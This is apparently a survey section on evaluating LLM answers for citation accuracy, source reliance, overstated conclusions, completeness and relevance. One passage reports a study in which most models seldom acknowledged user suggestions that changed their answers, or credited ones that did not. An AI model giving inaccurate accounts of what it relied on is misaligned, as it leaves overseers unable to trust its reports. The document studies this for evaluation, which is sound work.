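Liu, Zhou and Labbe (2026) collected 1,034 citations in *SciCiteVal* and paired each with a passage from the cited paper. They labelled 302 as correct, 302 as incorrect because they misstate the source, and 430 as unrelated because the cited paper is on a different subject. They divided the incorrect citations into five categories. Unrelated citations can arise by accident. For example, a fault in the system that links DOIs to papers led thousands of unrelated studies to cite an article about moth pheromones, one of them in a sentence about electronic devices.

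In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu and colleagues relabelled part of this material with their nine categories of error and added new examples, for a total of 1,453 citations. They then tested eight models. With the nine categories merged into one, so that each verdict was either correct or incorrect, the models' average F1 score was 94.5 out of 100. When a model also had to name the error, the average fell to 53.5, and the best model scored 60.1. These F1 scores give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

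The results for individual labels show where the difficulty lies.

| Label | F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 92–99 |
| Correct | 78–86 |
| Numeric error | 73–87 |
| Entity error (a wrong name, place or similar detail) | 39–55 |
| Over-generalization | 28–53 |
| Over-specific | 17–52 |
| Partial evidence | 19–43 |

The score of 94.5 is probably too high. Merging the error categories can't change the F1 score for the "correct" label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78 on that label, so its average over two labels could be at most 89, but the published figure is 91.8. The broad finding still holds, because even 89 is far above the scores for identifying the type of error. A model's warning that something is wrong with a citation therefore deserves more trust than its explanation of what is wrong.

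When the researchers replaced a name or technical term with a wrong one, models tended to correct it silently before judging the citation, so they missed the error. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores for naming errors by 13 points on average, but made little difference to how well they judged whether a citation was correct.

The test is easier than real checking in two ways. The models received the relevant passage, so they didn't have to find it in a long paper. The incorrect citations were also deliberate distortions rather than authors' real mistakes, as *RefVerifier* (2026) notes of SciCiteVal. Real mistakes are common enough to study. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals which estimated that about a quarter of citations misquoted their source in some way and about 12% of all citations did so seriously.

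### Did the model use the source?

A source can support a statement without having played any part in producing it. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a program then attached the closest match from 100 retrieved passages to each statement. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had passages to work from. Gao and colleagues found that the answers written from memory were often correct but worded unlike any passage, which made matches hard to find. Some statements were supported by their citations, even though the passages were attached too late to influence them. Citation recall doesn't distinguish these citations from ones the model relied on.

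Readers don't always need to know whether the model used the source it cites. To confirm that a trial lasted 12 weeks, a reader only needs the source to support the claim. But if a journal retracts the report of the trial, a reader may want to know which parts of the answer depended on it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, add that a model's answer corroborates the source if the model would have given it anyway, but not if the model merely repeats the source. That corroboration may be weaker than it looks, because the model could have learned the fact from the same source during training.

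An evaluator can test a source by removing it from the model's input and checking whether the answer changes. To test source 1, the evaluator would first ask how long the trial lasted with source 1 in the input, and the model might answer "12 weeks". The evaluator would then ask four more times without source 1.

| Times it still answers "12 weeks" without the source | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 4 | The source influenced the answer |
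| 2 of 4 | Unclear, so not scored |
| 3 or 4 of 4 | The source did not influence the answer |

If the first answer doesn't match the source, the source also counts as having no influence. The evaluator then compares this verdict with the model's statement about what it relied on. The model can fail by leaving out information that changed its answer or by crediting information that didn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading models on questions that came with a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, acknowledging 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and crediting 23% of those that had not. Averaging each model's success rates on the two kinds of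 case gives scores between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

These figures concern user suggestions, and models may be more willing to credit a document than a user's hint. The researchers did include retrieved passages when they trained four small open models to report correctly what they relied on. They used the removal test to label each training example and rewrote only the final line, where the model names what it used. Scores on the main test, which used user suggestions, rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting their reliance on other kinds of information.

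Changing a source can be a better test of whether the model used it than removing it. If the model learned a fact in training, it will give the same answer with or without a passage that states it. But if the evaluator changes the passage to say that a trial lasted 16 weeks and the model answers "16 weeks", the passage almost certainly caused the answer. Zhou and colleagues used both true and false suggestions, and found that models rarely gave a false answer unless the suggestion had influenced them.

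Removal has another weakness when several sources agree. If two documents both give the trial's length, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Neither would count as influential, even if the model could not have given the length with both removed.

Van Dort and Heuss identified the components inside a small open model that led it to add a citation, then changed their strength. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right. Weakening a smaller group of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a slight loss of accuracy. That citations could be added or removed with so little effect on the answers suggests that the model does not cite a document simply because it took the answer from it.

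The components did less well on questions that needed several documents. The model cited exactly the right set of documents in 0.1% of cases before the change and 2.4% after. Most of the work also used short questions about single facts, such as the capital of Uganda.

The removal test measures something slightly different from faithfulness. A model might take a fact from a document and cite the document, even though it could also have recalled the fact without it. That citation is faithful because the model relied on the document, but the removal test counts it as a false credit.

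## When does an answer misrepresent evidence that partly supports it?

A model can rely on a source, cite it correctly and still mislead readers about the source's findings. Sentence 1 of the migraine answer, "The drug reduces migraine days in adults of all ages", openly overstates the trial's findings, so a careful checker would notice that the trial included nobody over 65. Deleting "of all ages" makes the fault harder to see. "The drug reduces migraine days in adults" is close to the wording a trial report might use, and many support checks would pass it. But a 75-year-old reader would probably assume it applied to them.

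The table shows five ways to overstate evidence. The findings in its last three rows are additions to the invented example.

| Fault | What the evidence shows | Wording in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Migraine days fell more on the drug than on placebo over 12 weeks | The drug reduces migraine days |
| Wider population | The trial included adults aged 18 to 65 | The drug works in adults of all ages |
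| Association turned into cause | People who slept longer had fewer migraine days | Sleeping longer prevents migraine |
| Tentative result stated as settled | The drug may shorten attacks, but few patients recorded their length | The drug shortens attacks |
| One side of a mixed literature | One trial found a benefit and another found none | A trial shows that the drug works |

The last fault is the hardest to catch by checking citations, because the trial that the answer cites really did find a benefit.

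### Summaries that widen a study's conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the simplest case, in which a model summarises one text. They collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three changes of wording:

- from a specific or counted group to a whole category, as in "most of the patients improved" and "patients improve"
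- from past to present tense, as in "the drug reduced" and "the drug reduces"
- from a description to a recommendation, as in "the drug helped" and "doctors should prescribe the drug"

According to one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo.

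Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 20 contained a conclusion of one of the broader kinds. Depending on the prompt, so did 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 76 to 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The researchers also compared some models' summaries with those that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles.

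Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

These figures measure how often models changed the scope of a conclusion, not how often they misled anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not check whether the broader statement was justified. Many trials may support a general statement even if one abstract words it cautiously. A summary that copies an exaggerated abstract would also pass. Abstracts may be a poor standard, too, because they can omit caution that authors express elsewhere in a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises this concern about models that paywalls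 keep from reading full papers. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the last of their ten models in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all.

### How SmoothScore works

A research report draws conclusions from many documents, so there is no single original to compare it with. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim *smoothed* if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies.

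The SmoothScore method has five steps. Suppose a report cites source 1 and a second trial that covered the same ages but found no benefit. The report then concludes that the drug reduces migraine days in adults of all ages.

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each whole, with its hedges and conditions, instead of splitting it into atomic claims.
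2. **Collect evidence for and against.** One agent searches every document the report cites for findings that support the conclusion. A second, sceptical agent searches the same documents for findings that contradict or limit it. Here the first would return the results of source 1, and the second would return the age limit and the result of the other trial.
3. **List the aspects.** A model works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents address, such as the size of the benefit and the ages of the participants, and merges duplicates.
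4. **Sort the evidence.** Each finding goes under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours, so that the judge can compare like with like.
5. **Score the conclusion.** An LLM judge (GPT-5) decides how much the conclusion would have to change to represent the evidence fairly.

The judge may use only the evidence collected. It must consider how strong the conclusion is, not just count the findings on each side. For example, one failed trial refutes "always works" but not "can work". The examples below show how the scale might apply if source 1 were the only evidence.

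| Score | Smallest repair needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | In a 12-week trial, adults aged 18 to 65 had slightly fewer migraine days on the drug than on placebo |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Adults aged 18 to 65 have slightly fewer migraine days on the drug than on placebo |
| 3 | Change the scope, strength or certainty but keep the direction | The drug reduces migraine days in adults of all ages |
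| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion | The drug is very effective and easy to tolerate |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The drug works better than other migraine drugs |

Adding the second trial could raise sentence 1 from 3 to 4, because the evidence would then be mixed even for people under 65.

### How often research agents smooth their conclusions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four question sets. Luna and Sol are versions of GPT-5.6, and both they and the two Claude models had web search. Gemini Deep Research is a commercial research agent, while DR Tulu and QUEST are open ones. The middle columns, calculated from the published scores, show the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more. The last column shows how the share that scored 4 or 5 ranged across the four sets.

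| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1–3% |
| Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 22–35% |

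Most of the questions concern AI and computer science, so the rates for medical questions could be different.

Some faults recurred across systems. Agents often combined separate findings into a conclusion that no study had tested. In one report, an agent listed three techniques that each save computing time in some settings and concluded that using all three "ensures" fast responses, although nobody had tried them together. Agents also left out the conditions of an experiment or used phrases such as "definitively proves". They seemed more likely to overstate findings when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because they dropped qualifications to justify their choice.

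The number of documents Gemini Deep Research cited probably doesn't explain its high scores. It cited more than any other system on nearly every question set, which gave the sceptical agent more places to find objections, but within any one system, reports that cited more documents had little or no tendency to score worse.

### Does reading the documents help?

Agents often cite pages they have not opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search extracts, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%, but its search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much text it had seen from the pages it didn't open.

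Opening the cited pages does not by itself prevent smoothing. On the same questions, QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. It received only extracts, which another model had chosen to match what QUEST was looking for, and these may have omitted contrary findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite their own reports on 61 of the questions. For some versions, the models received the full text of the documents they had cited and could not search. For some, they received calibration instructions, which told them to state the conditions of each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive wording only when the evidence clearly justified it.

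| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the rate for both models. A model told to state the limits of a result can do so only if it has access to them. Peters and Chin-Yee found that an accuracy prompt had the opposite effect. The instructions here may have worked better because they named specific faults instead of asking for accuracy in general, though the models and tasks also differed. The instructions also closely match the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement may come from wording that suits the judge. Human ratings of the rewritten reports would help show how much.

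### How far to trust the scores

To validate the judge, two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims on the same scale without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge agreed with the first annotator about as often, giving the same score to 56% of the claims and coming within one point on 93%.

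Agreement was weaker on the claims that the judge flagged by scoring them 3 or more, where it matters most. The first annotator gave only 62% of these claims a score of 3 or more. If that rate held everywhere, annotators would confirm flags on about 18% of Luna's conclusions on ResearcherBench and 58% of Gemini Deep Research's. These are not corrected totals, because annotators might also find faults that the judge missed.

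The judge may also exaggerate the differences between systems. On the annotated claims, the first annotator gave Luna an average of 1.96 and Gemini Deep Research 2.71, a gap of 0.75 points. The judge's averages were 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the same claims higher, with averages of 2.88 and 4.42. All the judges ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the ranking is better supported than the percentages.

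The scoring instructions leave room for disagreement between a 3 and a 4. The score should be 3 if the evidence against a conclusion is as direct and broad as the evidence for it, and 4 if the evidence leaves the question "genuinely two-sided". Two equally good trials with opposite results seem to fit both descriptions.

A separate test suggests that the evidence SmoothScore collects is useful. When Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only that evidence, their scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points respectively. When they used the full documents instead, which were five to ten times as long, their scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points.

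### When sources contradict each other

FActScore assumes that its sources agree, so a claim can pass if one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each atomic claim with each document separately. A language model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and partial support counts as support.

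The method gives two scores, and lower is better for both. CS-C is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. CS-R is the average, over all claims, of

*c* / (*s* + *c*)

where *s* is the number of documents that support the claim and *c* the number that contradict it. Suppose an answer about the migraine drug makes three claims.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Conflict? | Ratio |
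|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces migraine days | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| It rarely causes nausea | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| The first trial lasted 12 weeks | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |

CS-C is two out of three, or 0.67, and CS-R is 0.75 divided by three, or 0.25.

The labelling step works well on clear cases. On 2,293 test items assembled from existing datasets, it found 90% of the conflicts and correctly labelled 98% of the items without one as conflict-free. Many of the items contained a planted false passage, which is probably easier to spot than a disagreement between two careful studies.

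The scores are harder to interpret for a whole report. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports on 100 contested topics, and instructions to hedge barely helped. Under the most detailed instructions, GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C fell only from 0.51 to 0.50, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.54 to 0.56. The researchers suspect that part of the problem is how the method splits text. It can turn a balanced sentence such as "one trial found a benefit and another found none" into two claims, each contradicted by a different document, so the report gets a worse score for describing the disagreement. The method also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a reliable reference work.

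ConflictScore would also miss the fault in sentence 1 if source 1 were the only evidence. The trial partly supports the sentence and does not contradict it, because it had no patients over 65, so both scores would be zero. SmoothScore's sceptical agent is designed to catch sentences that leave out this kind of limit.

### Evidence the agent never found

Both methods examine only the documents they receive. If a report cited three favourable trials and its agent had missed an unfavourable one, SmoothScore could still give the report's conclusion a perfect score.

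This can happen without any intention to mislead. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that an early favourable result can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more favourable pages and stop before it finds a contrary one. Every citation may be accurate even though the documents are a one-sided sample. Singha Roy and colleagues cite the DeepTRACE audit, which found that research agents gave one-sided answers to debate questions.

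To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues fixed the set of studies available for each of 200 medical review questions and scored each study from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Two models searched each set for four rounds. When the researchers put the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24.

Their correction, called CESS, estimates the average for the whole set from the few studies read. It starts from

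*M* + (1 / *K*) × Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

Here *m* is a study's predicted score before anyone reads it, and *M* is the average prediction for all *N* studies. The sum covers the studies the agent read, *Y* is the actual score of each, and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. The agent would pick a given study with probability *p*, and the search would last until the round of that pick with probability *s*. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to studies the agent was unlikely to reach, because they represent others it skipped. CESS then moves the result partway back towards *M*, because an estimate from a few studies is unstable.

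The correction reduced the effect of order from 0.24 to 0.15, but it reduced the average error only from 0.17 to 0.16. It worked much better on a public research agent answering different questions, where the error fell by 60%. The correction requires a fixed set of documents and a record of the agent's probabilities, and an outside evaluator seldom has either. Gemini Deep Research, for example, returns its report and links but no record of its search. An outside evaluator can still search separately for contrary evidence and check whether the report mentions it.

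### Where does fair summary end?

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission is a distortion only if it matters. SmoothScore tests whether correcting a claim would materially change the conclusion of a reader who had accepted it. The result depends on the reader, since the age limit in the migraine trial makes no difference to a 40-year-old choosing a drug but could change a 75-year-old's decision.

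People also differ in how widely they think the same conclusion applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, who rated how widely each applied on a five-point scale. For unqualified conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", biomedical researchers' ratings were about half a point lower than laypeople's, while ChatGPT-5's were a quarter of a point higher and DeepSeek's half a point higher. A specialist might therefore accept "the drug reduces migraine days" as a fair account of one trial, while a patient might take it to mean that the drug will work for them.

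When asked how to report a typical positive result, 64% of the human participants preferred "this study suggests that" the treatment is effective, and only 6% chose the bare statement that it is effective. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement 52% of the time, with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts. A strict standard would count this choice as a fault, but some human participants worried that too much hedging makes a result sound weaker than it is.

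Annotators also disagree about how much outside knowledge they may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) created a separate label for sentences that follow from the source only with the help of outside facts. One such sentence said a golfer had won the Masters Tournament six times, when the source mentioned only the green jackets that winners receive. On average, about 9% of the sentences in the summaries they studied received this label. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful to the source, so counting sentences with the separate label as errors too could more than double a model's measured error rate.

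A second label covers sentences with two readings. In one summary, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, but the source did not date the move, so the sentence is accurate only if "in 2007" refers to the protests. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) recommends removing such cases before scoring. Removing them would make annotators agree more often, but an ambiguous sentence can still mislead readers, so evaluators should report how many they remove.

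## What has the answer left out, and what does not belong in it?

The checks so far all start from something in the answer, such as a claim or a citation. If the model had answered the migraine question with only "The trial lasted 12 weeks" and cited source 1, factual precision, citation precision and citation recall would all be 100%, but the answer would be almost useless to someone choosing a drug. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks can find unsupported statements but can't penalise missing knowledge. A developer who selects models on precision alone will tend to get short answers that include only safe facts.

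To measure what an answer leaves out, an evaluator needs a standard that doesn't come from the answer. The simplest standard is a target number of facts.

### Counting supported claims with F1@K

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, the work that introduced SAFE, combine precision with such a target. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported claims a reader would want. Then

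precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If *S* is zero, so is F1@K. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, adding more can't raise recall.

Setting aside the remark about Greek, the migraine answer has two supported claims (the approval and the trial's length) and three unsupported ones. If *K* is 4, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1@K is about 0.44. The one-sentence reply has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.40. Which answer scores higher depends on *K*.

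| *K* | Six-sentence answer | One-sentence reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Wei and colleagues base *K* on the length of answer that people prefer, and found that the ranking of models changes little once *K* is large enough. They developed the measure for 2,280 broad requests, such as "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?", where many facts would be welcome. It suits narrow questions less well, because it counts correct facts regardless of which ones they are. If the migraine answer also correctly gave the colour of the tablet and the manufacturer's address, *S* would rise to 4 and F1@K to 0.73. Adding the nausea figure and the true difference from placebo instead would raise the score by the same amount.

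### Nuggets in the TREC track

To check whether an answer includes what it should, someone first has to list what that is. Researchers who study search engines have done this since 2003 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call each item a *nugget*, meaning a fact that an assessor can mark as either present in an answer or missing from it. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

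*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in TREC's track for retrieval-augmented generation, which began in 2024. The questions came from Bing search logs, and answers were limited to 400 words. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade.

1. A person or a model picks out the documents that are at least related to the question.
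2. Someone writes nuggets from those documents, each a short phrase such as "African rulers sold slaves to European traders".
3. Each nugget gets a label. The sale of slaves was vital, and the lasting harm to Africa was okay.
4. An assessor reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The wording can differ as long as the meaning matches.

The main score is the fraction of the vital nuggets on the list that the answer fully supports, with partial support counted as zero.

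Writing a list of nuggets from scratch took a NIST assessor about two and a half hours per question, and editing a machine-made draft took about one hour. The researchers therefore built AutoNuggetizer, which uses GPT-4o for every step. The model reads the related documents a few at a time, updates a running list of up to 30 nuggets, labels them, and keeps the 20 most important. It then checks each answer against the list.

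They ranked 45 submissions by automatic score and again by human score, then measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 when people edited the nuggets and matched them to answers, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order. It was 0.73 when people wrote the nuggets from scratch and matched them, but that comparison covered only 20 questions.

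Agreement was much weaker on single questions. With edited nuggets, tau averaged 0.49 within a question, so about one pair of answers in four was ranked in the wrong order. Tau rose to 0.66 when people supplied the nuggets and GPT-4o only did the matching. To tell which of two answers is more complete, an evaluator should therefore have a person write or edit the list of nuggets, and can leave more of the matching to software.

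The scores are less stable than the rankings. In 2024, GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the NIST assessors and often gave partial support where they gave full support. The following year, the model was more lenient than people. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 20 submissions that both people and GPT-4.1 had matched against the same edited nuggets. On average, people found 25% of the vital nuggets and GPT-4.1 found 34%, and all 20 submissions scored higher with the model. A figure such as "half of the vital facts" means little unless the evaluator also reports who or what did the matching.

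The 2025 questions were longer. Software built each one from a group of related queries to imitate a request from someone doing research. One question covered athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport and several other subjects. The organisers split each question into its subjects and counted a subject as covered if the answer fully supported at least one nugget about it. The submission with the best human score covered 70% of the subjects but only 39% of the vital nuggets, so an answer can mention most of what someone asked about and still omit most of the essential facts.

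### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. It can include nuggets, but also criteria that aren't about facts, such as whether the answer avoids jargon or asks for information it needs.

OpenAI's HealthBench is a widely used example. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each health conversation. There are about 48,000 criteria in all. GPT-4.1 checks each response against its criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

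Completeness is one of five categories that HealthBench scores, along with accuracy, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines it as including all essential and relevant information, and warns that even an accurate answer may be inadequate if it omits key steps, risks or next actions. The nausea in the migraine trial is such a risk. Because the overall score combines the five categories, a model can raise it by communicating better while leaving out just as much, so anyone interested in omissions needs the separate completeness score.

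Some omissions matter more than others. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu et al., 2026) tested research agents on 150 tasks based on topics trending on social media. A language model drafted the rubrics and people refined them. Each task's writers then imagined an answer that failed on just one point and rated how useful it would still be. The table applies their four levels to the migraine question, using invented examples.

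| If an answer misses only this point, it is | Example |
|---|---|
| Unhelpful | The effect compared with placebo |
| Deficient | Nausea |
| Acceptable, but deficient if it misses several such points | The ages studied |
| Acceptable | The trial's length |

*DailyReport* also separates whether an answer addresses a point from whether it gets that point right. The judge first decides whether the agent did what each part of the task asked, and checks facts only where it did. The best system, GPT-5.4 with search, scored 98% for following instructions and 84% for factual accuracy. Its overall usefulness rating was 2.89, slightly below 3, which means "acceptable". Most of its shortfall came from what it said about the requested points rather than from leaving them out.

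### Scoring the migraine answer

Suppose an expert decides that a good answer to the migraine question needs four points, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Experts weight criteria the same way in *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and work tasks.

| Required point | What the answer contains | Credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 fewer migraine days a month than on placebo | 1.8 fewer | No | 1.0 |
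| 9% stopped because of nausea | Nothing | No | 0.8 |
| The trial included ages 18 to 65 | "All ages" | No | 0.6 |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Yes | 0.3 |

The answer gives one of the four points, so its completeness is 25%. With weights, it scores 0.3 out of 2.7, or 11%. If the expert marked only the effect and the nausea as vital, its score on vital nuggets would be zero.

The wording of the list also matters. If the criteria had been "compares the drug with placebo" and "mentions the ages of patients", a lenient judge could have accepted the false figure and the false age range, and completeness would have been 75%. To prevent this, experts in *LifeSearch* specify the expected value, its unit, the period it applies to and how much error to allow, so the judge can decide without searching the web.

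### Who decides what an answer needs?

The list above suits a typical adult with migraine. A 75-year-old would probably call the ages studied vital, and someone who expects to take the drug for years would care more about the trial's length. An evaluation usually has one list per question, so whoever writes the list has to assume a particular reader and should state that assumption in the question. *DailyReport* draws its tasks partly from comments by real users, so they reflect what some people wanted to know, though mainly people who comment on trending posts.

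Models and people also differ in the share of nuggets they mark as vital. On the same TREC questions, NIST assessors marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66% to 70% of its own.

When reviewers agree closely about the items on a list, the list may still be incomplete, because it is easier to agree that an item belongs than to notice that another is missing. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test that compares research reports with one another, language models selected or generated candidate criteria from the rubrics of earlier benchmarks. Three reviewers then decided whether to keep, revise or remove each candidate. They were unanimous 93% of the time, but this is little evidence that the lists were complete.

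A draft may even make gaps harder to see. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) therefore has the checker flag any criterion that covers one item from a larger group or one step of a procedure. The checker then searches for the full set from scratch, so the draft doesn't limit what it looks for. If a draft for the migraine question listed only nausea, the checker would search for the drug's other common side effects.

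*DRBench Pro* uses almost no human judgment about what is important. Its software starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links up to three steps away, and has a model turn each link it keeps into a criterion. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The agent writing the report sees only a broad research question. The software scores breadth (how many main directions a report covers) separately from depth (how far it follows each one). Separate scores would distinguish a report that mentions ten subjects briefly from one that explores two of them thoroughly, even if both met the same number of criteria.

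Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage of the 16 agents, at 57%. This score is more useful for comparing agents than for judging whether a report is complete enough, because each task has about 306 criteria on average, and some, such as a link between two Wikipedia pages, may not matter to the person asking.

### When a list goes out of date

If a new trial included people up to 80, a model that reported it correctly could lose credit under the migraine list, while a model that repeated the old age limit would pass. One *DailyReport* task asks about Chinese universities in the top 100 of the 2026 QS rankings. Its facts stay fixed because it names the year, but fewer people will want the answer once the 2027 rankings appear. Han and colleagues also worry that fixed tasks can end up in the training data of later models.

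They update their tasks regularly for these reasons, but a model's score can then change because the questions changed. Stating a period in each criterion, as *LifeSearch* does, keeps the list usable for longer, provided the question asks about the same period. For example, asking "What had trials shown by June 2026?" instead of "What do trials show?" keeps the answer stable.

### Relevant sources, statements and answers

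Relevance can fail at three levels. A model may retrieve a source that doesn't help answer the question, include a statement that doesn't help, or write an entire answer that doesn't address the question.

The 2025 TREC track scored the relevance of **sources** from 0 to 4. An unrelated passage gets 0, and a related but overly general one gets 1. A passage gets 2 if it addresses one part of the request, 3 if it addresses two or three, and 4 if it addresses four or more. If the parts of the migraine question were the effect, the ages, the length of the trial and side effects, source 1 would get 4. A detailed safety report on nausea would get only 2, even if it were the best source on that subject. The scale favours broad sources, so a low score isn't a good reason to reject a source that the answer cites for one specific fact. Judging relevance is also hard for software. In a separate TREC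 task that tested this, the best submissions agreed with human assessors in only 30% to 34% of comparisons.

FActScore counts irrelevant statements as failures in its published scores, while SAFE filters them out. The remark about Greek would therefore lower the migraine answer's FActScore but not change its SAFE score.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, dropped the filter from their own checker because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. They also cite earlier work in which the filter removed relevant claims. However, their requests took the form "Tell me a bio of" someone, and almost any fact about a person belongs in a biography. Answers to narrow questions have more room for irrelevant statements, though the human check by Amatya and colleagues showed that the filter makes mistakes there too.

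For **whole answers**, a common score comes from RAGAS, a framework for testing retrieval-augmented generation that Es, James and colleagues published in 2024. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. Software then converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the original question. The score is

(1 / *n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

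where *q* is the original question, *q*ᵢ is one of the *n* generated questions, and sim measures how close the two are in meaning. From the migraine answer, the model might generate "Does this drug prevent migraine?", which is close to what the person asked. From "Many people find migraine distressing", it would generate something quite different.

The score does not measure accuracy, so an incorrect claim of 10 fewer migraine days would score as well as the correct figure. It is also poorly suited to finding padding, because one sentence about the origin of a word would barely change the questions that a model generates from the whole answer.

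### How irrelevant sentences raise other scores

Suppose the migraine answer had no remark about Greek, and the model then added true sentences about the history of the word "migraine", each citing a dictionary that supports it. The table shows the effect of adding these sentences if the evaluator has no relevance filter.

| | No added sentences | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 40% | 50% | 63% |
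| Citation precision | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Citation recall | 20% | 33% | 50% |
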